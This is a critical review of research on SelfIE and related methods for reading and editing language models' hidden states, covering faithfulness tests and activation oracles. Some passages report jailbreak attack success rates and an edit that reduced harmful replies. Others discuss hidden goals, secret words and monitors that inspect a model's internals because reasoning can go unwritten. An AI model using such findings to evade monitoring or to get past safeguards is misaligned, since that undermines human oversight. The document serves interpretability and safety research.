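For a quantitative test, Chen and colleagues used Counterfact, a dataset for replacing facts in a model with false ones. They kept the 844 facts that LLaMA answered correctly and gave each a new answer at random. They edited the first two layers at which SelfIE descriptions contained the old answer. They took the target vectors from a prompt that told the model to assume the new answer, choosing vectors whose descriptions contained that answer.

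SelfIE compares its method with three others. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) makes a small, calculated change to the weights of one MLP. RepE (representation engineering) finds a direction for a concept from many example hidden states and uses it to control the model. Fine-tuning continues training the model on the new fact.

| Method | New answer on the original prompt (efficacy) | New answer on a paraphrase | Unrelated fact still correct (specificity) | Harmonic mean, recalculated |
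|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised Control | 58.40% | 36.12% | 90.43% | 53.7% |
| ROME | 50.95% | 33.29% | 94.94% | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.12% | 12.40% | 54.39% | 27.0% |
| RepE | 10.10% | 3.01% | 98.01% | 6.8% |

The harmonic mean is an average that falls sharply if any one score is low. The preprint reports harmonic means of 59.77 percent for Supervised Control and 56.92 percent for ROME, but these do not match the three scores listed beside them, although its figures for fine-tuning and RepE do. Recalculating the means from the listed scores does not change the ranking.

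The model's size put two of the competing methods at a disadvantage. Full fine-tuning took too much compute at 70 billion parameters, so Chen and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer. ROME needs gradients from the output back to the edited layer, so they could edit only the last five layers and chose layer 75. ROME's developers designed it for the middle layers, where they found that models recall facts. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Supervised Control is practical on a large model with limited hardware, but weak evidence that it would beat ROME under equal conditions.

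It also does not show how much the descriptions contributed. The target vectors came from a prompt that stated the new answer, so a researcher could have taken the vector at the answer's last token without a description. Chen and colleagues do not report fact edits with layers or targets chosen without descriptions.

#### Humans and aliens

A second test did include a random edit for comparison. Chen and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios in which the model had to prioritize humans or aliens, for example as headline acts at a galactic music festival. Each prompt instructed the model to treat humans as more important. They edited layer 6 with one pair of vectors. The input came from the word "than" in "more important than", and the target came from "equal" in a sentence about treating aliens as equals, at layer 50. The edit took two updates and about 20 seconds.

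| Answers to 100 new scenarios | Humans first | Equal weight | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| After the edit | 2% | 96% | 2% |
| After an edit with a random input and target | 95% | 1% | 4% |

The random edit shows that not every disturbance of layer 6 makes the model favour equality. It does not show how much the description mattered, because the target vector came from a sentence that already called for equal treatment. A stricter comparison would use other vectors from that sentence whose descriptions are unrelated to equality.

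Chen and colleagues say the edit embeds fairness in the model's reasoning. But the edit could also have stopped the model from processing the instruction, since the edited position lies inside the phrase "more important than". They do not report how the unedited model answers without the instruction. If it already tends to answer "Equal", removing the instruction's effect would be enough to produce the result.

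### Reinforcement Control

Reinforcement Control replaces the target vector of Supervised Control with a judge, either a person or a language model, that decides whether a description is acceptable. Chen and colleagues used LLaMA itself as the judge. The reward $R$ is $-1$ if the judge finds harmful objects in the description and $+1$ otherwise.

A verdict on a piece of text provides no gradient for adjusting the layer, because generating text involves picking one token after another. Chen and colleagues therefore use a proxy loss. With $\tilde h = F_\theta^{\ell}(h^{\ell-1})_i$ for the layer's current output, it is

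$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -R\big(\mathrm{SelfIE}(\tilde h)\big)\cdot\frac{\tilde h^{\top}\,\mathrm{sg}(\tilde h)}{\lVert \mathrm{sg}(\tilde h)\rVert^2}.$$

- $\mathrm{SelfIE}(\tilde h)$ is the description of the output, and $R$ is the judge's reward for it.
- $\mathrm{sg}$ means "stop gradient". It makes the training procedure treat a copy of the current output as a fixed vector.
- The fraction measures how far the output extends in the direction of that fixed copy. Before the update it always equals 1, but its gradient is not zero.
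- The minus sign makes training increase the fraction after a positive reward and decrease it after a negative one.

Suppose the output were the vector $(3, 4)$, with a squared length of 25. The gradient of the fraction would then be $(3, 4)/25 = (0.12, 0.16)$. After a negative reward, a step of size 5 applied directly to the vector would give $(2.4, 3.2)$, which points in the same direction and is a fifth shorter. In practice, training changes the layer's weights, so the output can change direction too, but the loss doesn't specify a harmless idea to replace the harmful one.

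Kharlapenko and colleagues found that SelfIE describes vectors unreliably when they are too short. An edit could therefore make a harmful description disappear by shortening the vector, while leaving some of the information in place.

#### One training question, 388 harmful requests

The training prompt was a question about how to build a Molotov cocktail, without adversarial text. LLaMA already refused to answer it. But when Chen and colleagues used an interpretation prompt to ask for "the materials mentioned in the message", the interpretations of hidden states from many layers listed ingredients. They took this as evidence that safety training hides harmful knowledge without removing it. They applied eight updates to layer 15, each taking 30 seconds, and then tested the model on 388 harmful requests, with and without the adversarial text.

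| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies without the adversarial text | 1.84% | 1.79% |
| Harmful replies with the adversarial text | 89.06% | 4.4% |
| Known Counterfact facts still correct | 100% | 95.85% |

Chen and colleagues describe the drop under attack as an 84.66 percent reduction, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. In relative terms, harmful replies fell by about 95 percent. The edited model also lost roughly 35 of the 844 known facts. They do not report whether it also refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is a common side effect of making a model more cautious.

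### Erased knowledge or stronger refusal

Chen and colleagues interpret the result as the erasure of harmful knowledge. The training setup supports this interpretation because the judge received only descriptions of hidden states, so refusals were never rewarded. Most of the ingredients were also missing from new descriptions of the hidden states after the edit.

The training question concerned one weapon, yet the edited model also refused requests about credit card fraud, sabotaging a competitor and robbing a train. Lost knowledge does not easily explain this, because removing the ingredients of a firebomb should not remove knowledge of credit card fraud. The new replies also described the requested acts as illegal and unethical, so the model could still identify what the user was asking for. A stronger tendency to refuse would explain both observations. All 388 attacks used the same template,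 so the edit may also have made the model less sensitive to the adversarial text.

The descriptions made after the edit are weaker evidence than they appear, because the training rewarded the absence of harmful descriptions. SelfIE also uses the same model to produce the hidden states and to describe them. Vectors inserted at layer 3 pass through layer 15, so editing layer 15 also changes the model that describes them. Chen and colleagues do not mention using an unedited copy to describe the edited model's hidden states, which would separate changes in the hidden states from changes in how the model describes them.

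Research on removing knowledge from models uses more direct tests. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) counts a concept as erased if the model scores close to chance on questions about it, and checks whether adversarial attacks can bring the knowledge back. Chen and colleagues report no test of what the edited model still knows about weapons or fraud. Their results support the claim that the model stopped giving harmful answers to one kind of attack, but a stronger tendency to refuse is a more likely reason than lost knowledge.

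### Edits as evidence for descriptions

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit does not show that the edited component was necessary for the change or the best place to make it. This matters for SelfIE because editing seems a natural way to confirm its descriptions. If SelfIE finds an idea at some layer, and changing that layer changes the behavior as expected, the description would appear to be right. Many interpretability studies use this kind of argument.

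In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted language-model alignment methods to find the best possible edit at any given location. In one example where the evidence for a particular location looked strong, the best edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the whole model. They conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behavior.

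Their result applies most directly to the choice of layer in SelfIE edits. Training can make a layer produce a new vector regardless of what it encoded before, so the edit can succeed even if the original description was wrong. The random edit in the humans-and-aliens test doesn't rule this out, because it changed both the input and the target. Trying the same "equal" target at other layers and positions would show whether the description had identified a special place.

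The edits are better evidence about the target vectors. SelfIE described one vector in terms of the worth of all individuals, and training layer 6 to produce that vector moved the model towards equal treatment. This suggests the vector encodes something related to equality in a form that later layers can use. However, a researcher would have expected the same result from reading the source sentence, so the description added little.

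An edit would be more informative where the description contains something that the text does not, such as the name "McLean" for the question about Donald McQueen. Researchers could remove whatever encodes that name at layer 50 and see whether the model still invents a psychiatrist. Chen and colleagues did not try this or test the trolley or syrup readings with edits.

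## Controlled tests of whether the descriptions are faithful

A description is faithful, and not just plausible, if it reports what the hidden state encodes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warned that the layers after the insertion point can add information. A correct description can therefore have several origins. The target model, whose hidden state is being studied, may have computed the fact in the original pass. The hidden state may instead encode only the wording of the input, and the reader may infer the rest. Or the reader may produce the description from a familiar association, without using the hidden state. Most tests designed to distinguish these cases date from 2025 and 2026.

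### Answering from the input text alone

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, researchers at Northeastern University and Harvard asked whether readouts give privileged information, which is information about a model that is available from its internal states but not from its input and output text. They reused six kinds of fact from earlier studies and used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as both target and reader. The Patchscopes reader received one hidden state. A trained reader, fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states, received the hidden states of every token in a layer. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the model the input text and the question, but no hidden states.

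| Fact to extract | Input text only | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Food's country | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Product's maker | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

The input text alone was enough to match the trained reader and beat Patchscopes, so these questions can't show whether a readout reveals anything beyond the input. Patchscopes was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it had only a single vector to work from. Its scores are also unstable. Its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers reran the experiment with the jobs in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors.

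A second experiment measured how much of the input survives in the hidden states. The researchers trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild the input text from hidden states at layer 15. The model recovered the text almost word for word when given the hidden states of every token, but when given only one hidden state, it tended to keep the sentence structure and lose the details. For example, "Pizza Hut Park" became "the Emirates Stadium".

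They then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. Text rebuilt from a whole layer again gave an average of 0.64. Text rebuilt from one hidden state gave about 0.3 with the better of two rebuilding models. Patchscopes averaged only about 0.1 when it used the same source layer and inserted at a single point, the start of the reader. This version is the closest to SelfIE, which inserts at one early layer. A hidden state therefore holds enough of the input for a reader to answer some questions by recovering the text, but the experiment doesn't show whether readers do this.

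### PersonaQA: facts that only the target knows

A cleaner test needs facts that the target has learned and the reader has not. For a dataset called PersonaQA, the same researchers invented people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned the target, but not the reader, on biographies and interviews of these people. They then took hidden states from prompts about a person and asked the reader for that person's attributes.

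In the first version, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The trained reader named the right country 72 percent of the time, but a model given only the text got 36 percent right by inferring the country from the name. The second version shuffles the attributes, so that Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. The trained reader's accuracy on countries fell to 3 percent. Readers' answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

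In the third version everything is invented, such as Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. Patchscopes and the trained reader both scored zero on all six attributes, although the researchers had confirmed that the target had learned the facts.

A score of zero is weaker evidence against the descriptions than it seems. The reader had to produce names it had never seen, and a description such as "a made-up country" would have counted as wrong. The facts may also have been missing from the hidden states, since a model can have learned where someone comes from but retrieve it only when a question requires it. In a larger version of the test, with 200 people and at most ten values per attribute, a linear probe averaged only 25 percent.

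The researchers used this larger version to vary the information the reader had. The averages below are calculated from their scores for the six attributes. The first row comes from the smaller dataset.

| Target knows the facts | Reader knows the facts | Patchscopes | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 35% | 24% |
| No | Yes | 37% | 27% |

With at most ten possible values, guessing alone would often succeed, especially for Patchscopes, which gets a try at each of the 32 insertion layers. But guessing doesn't explain why the scores stayed the same in the last row, where the target lacked the relevant knowledge. A faithful readout should have scored lower there, so the answers came from the reader's own knowledge.

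### What carries over to SelfIE

The researchers group SelfIE with Patchscopes but did not test SelfIE's prompts. They also used 8-billion-parameter models, while most of SelfIE's published results come from a 70-billion-parameter one. Their results for input text still apply fairly directly to SelfIE, because the target and reader models had the same weights in the Patchscopes runs, as they do in SelfIE.

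The PersonaQA results apply less directly to SelfIE, where the same model produces the hidden state and interprets it. A description that mentions Veloria would show that the model under study had learned about Veloria. But the original pass may have processed a person's name without retrieving the country, and the interpretation pass may then have retrieved it. The closest parallel is the last row of the table, where a model that has the fact reads a hidden state that lacks it. SelfIE is therefore better evidence of what a model has learned than of what it was using at a particular layer.

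The result also complicates using an unedited copy of the model to check SelfIE's edits. That copy would still contain information on how to make a Molotov cocktail, so it might list the ingredients even if they had disappeared from the edited model's hidden states.

### Purple broccoli described as green

A reader can override the vector even when it shares all its weights with the target. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, used the same model as target and reader and looked for cases where the context conflicts with what the model would normally predict. In their example, the model first processes "Here is a purple broccoli". They then insert the hidden state for "broccoli" into a question about whether the colour of "x" is green or purple, and the model answers "green".

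The full test used 1,146 nouns and the two colours that appear most often with each one in a large text collection. The original text always gave the less common colour. A model counted as biased on a noun if it preferred the more common colour without any context, whichever option came first. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, faithfulness was 11.84 to 28.47 percent lower for the biased cases than for the rest, and 18.84 percent lower on average.

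In the biased cases, the models' answers matched the colour in the context only 23 to 48 percent of the time. Random guessing between the two options would give 50 percent, so the answers were skewed towards the usual colour. SelfIE's relevancy score would probably miss such an error in an open-ended description, because a vector for broccoli makes "green" more likely than an ordinary placeholder does, whatever colour the text mentioned.

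Gong and colleagues propose a correction that uses a better baseline. Let $T$ be the prompt with the inserted vector and $T^*$ the same prompt with the plain word "broccoli" in place of the placeholder. The model gives each possible next token $y$ a raw score, or logit, $l(y \mid \cdot)$. The corrected probability is

$$p(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,l(y \mid T) - \alpha\,l(y \mid T^*)\big],$$

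where softmax turns scores into probabilities and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "green" scores 2.0 and "purple" 1.5 with the vector, and 3.0 and 0.5 with the plain word. With $\alpha = 1$, "green" gets $4.0 - 3.0 = 1.0$ and "purple" gets $3.0 - 0.5 = 2.5$, so the answer changes to "purple". In the steadier of two variants, the chosen token is added to both prompts before the next step.

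| Model | Colour from context, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.05% | 49.39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.10% | 71.66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.40% | 56.42% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.20% | 73.45% |

Gong and colleagues describe the largest gain as a relative improvement of 33 percent, but that figure matches the 33 percentage points gained by Llama 3 8B, whose rate more than doubled. The recovery suggests that many of these vectors did encode the colour and the reader failed to use it. However, the unusual colour was the right answer in every case, so the test doesn't show how often the correction would introduce errors for ordinary colours, such as describing green broccoli as purple. The method also needs a plain word to compare with, and there may be no such word for a late hidden state that encodes an intention or a half-finished inference.

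### Training models to explain themselves

Pepper and colleagues' adapter improved descriptions without changing the reader, but other researchers have trained the reader. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* compares untrained SelfIE with several models fine-tuned on labelled sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B.

The first score in the table is a language-model judge's rating of how well descriptions match the existing labels of new features. The second score is for full hidden states, which have no labels, so another model uses the description to predict how strongly the vector will respond to each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses, multiplied by 100.

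| Reader for Llama 3.1 8B | Match with feature labels | Prediction for full hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| SelfIE, untrained, best of five vector lengths | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The model explained its own hidden states better than a much larger related model with 70 billion parameters did. This advantage probably comes mostly from the similarity between the hidden states of the explaining model and those being explained, because Llama 3, an earlier version of the model, did about equally well. The 70-billion-parameter model also improved a good deal when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' hidden states.

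The second column matters more for SelfIE because it covers full hidden states, which SelfIE was designed to read. Training added only about six points there, and untrained SelfIE scored higher than both Qwen3 and the larger Llama. Best-of-five scoring overstates SelfIE's usefulness, because a user wouldn't know which of the five descriptions to trust.

The researchers also trained models to predict the results of experiments on themselves, such as what Qwen3 8B would answer if someone replaced part of its hidden states. After training on its own results, Qwen3 predicted the exact outcome in 64 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for Llama trained on the same results and 5 percent for untrained Qwen3. These predictions are easier to trust than a free-form description because researchers can check them by running the experiment.

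### Activation oracles and their confidence

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classifications and predictions of the words before or after a hidden state. They then tested the readers on target models with facts or habits that the readers had never encountered.

On a rebuilt, shuffled version of PersonaQA, training raised the accuracy of open models from about 5 percent to about 14 percent. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent, but the choice of training mixture made no clear difference for that model. In another test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. The word was not in the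 text, so the oracle can't have found it by reconstructing the input. Trained readers can therefore convey some privileged information, although they are wrong most of the time.

They also rarely signal doubt. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used the secret-word game to test whether four oracles could indicate when their answers were right. Asking the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings, on average, to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

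Asking the same question 20 times and measuring agreement worked much better. At a standard level of randomness, a correct answer had higher agreement than an incorrect one in 72 to 89 percent of comparisons, where chance would be 50 percent. The same test could easily be run on SelfIE. But it exposes only unstable guesses, and a reader model that always answers that broccoli is green would score perfect agreement.

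Accuracy was highest when Torrielli and colleagues had the oracle score each of the 20 possible words instead of answering in free text. It rose from 22–43 percent to 53–65 percent, depending on the oracle. In free text, generic words such as "secret" and "password" had displaced the correct word. The oracles had extracted more information from the hidden states than their free-text answers showed, but recovering it required a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal does not have.

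### Rebuilding the hidden state from its description

Labels limit all these training methods, because researchers need to know in advance what some hidden states contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by rewarding a description if another model can rebuild the hidden state from it. The researchers, at Anthropic, start with two copies of the target model. One writes a description $z$ of a hidden state $h$. The other, cut off at the layer that $h$ came from, sees only $z$ and produces an estimate $\hat h(z)$. Training reduces the average squared error

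$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2.$$

The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained, $1 - \mathcal{L}/\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2$, where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. This gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

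The two models could have developed a private code that looks like English, but this seems not to have happened, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. A harder problem is that a good summary of the input may be enough to rebuild much of the hidden state. The reward therefore doesn't distinguish descriptions of the model's internal processing from summaries of its input.

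It also does not prevent false statements. A substantial share of the descriptions' claims about the input were false, and this share stayed roughly flat through training even as the descriptions became more informative. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, a description might get the subject right but name a source that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. But the researchers could check only claims about the input, so these patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

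Editing the descriptions is one way to test those claims. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyme for "grab it" with "rabbit", and the description of its hidden state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit a mouse, then rebuilt a hidden state from each version. They added the difference to the model's real hidden state. The new line often ended in "mouse" or "house", but the method worked only about half the time.

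Such a change might only make the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment is more convincing. The user asked for an odd number, but under a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The edit contained no number for the model to copy. It also came from the description, not from a search for a vector that would produce the desired answer, so Wang and Veitch's objection to edits as evidence is weaker here.

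Descriptions have also led to discoveries that researchers could confirm independently. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

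Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes it riskier to rely on written reasoning to catch misbehavior. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.
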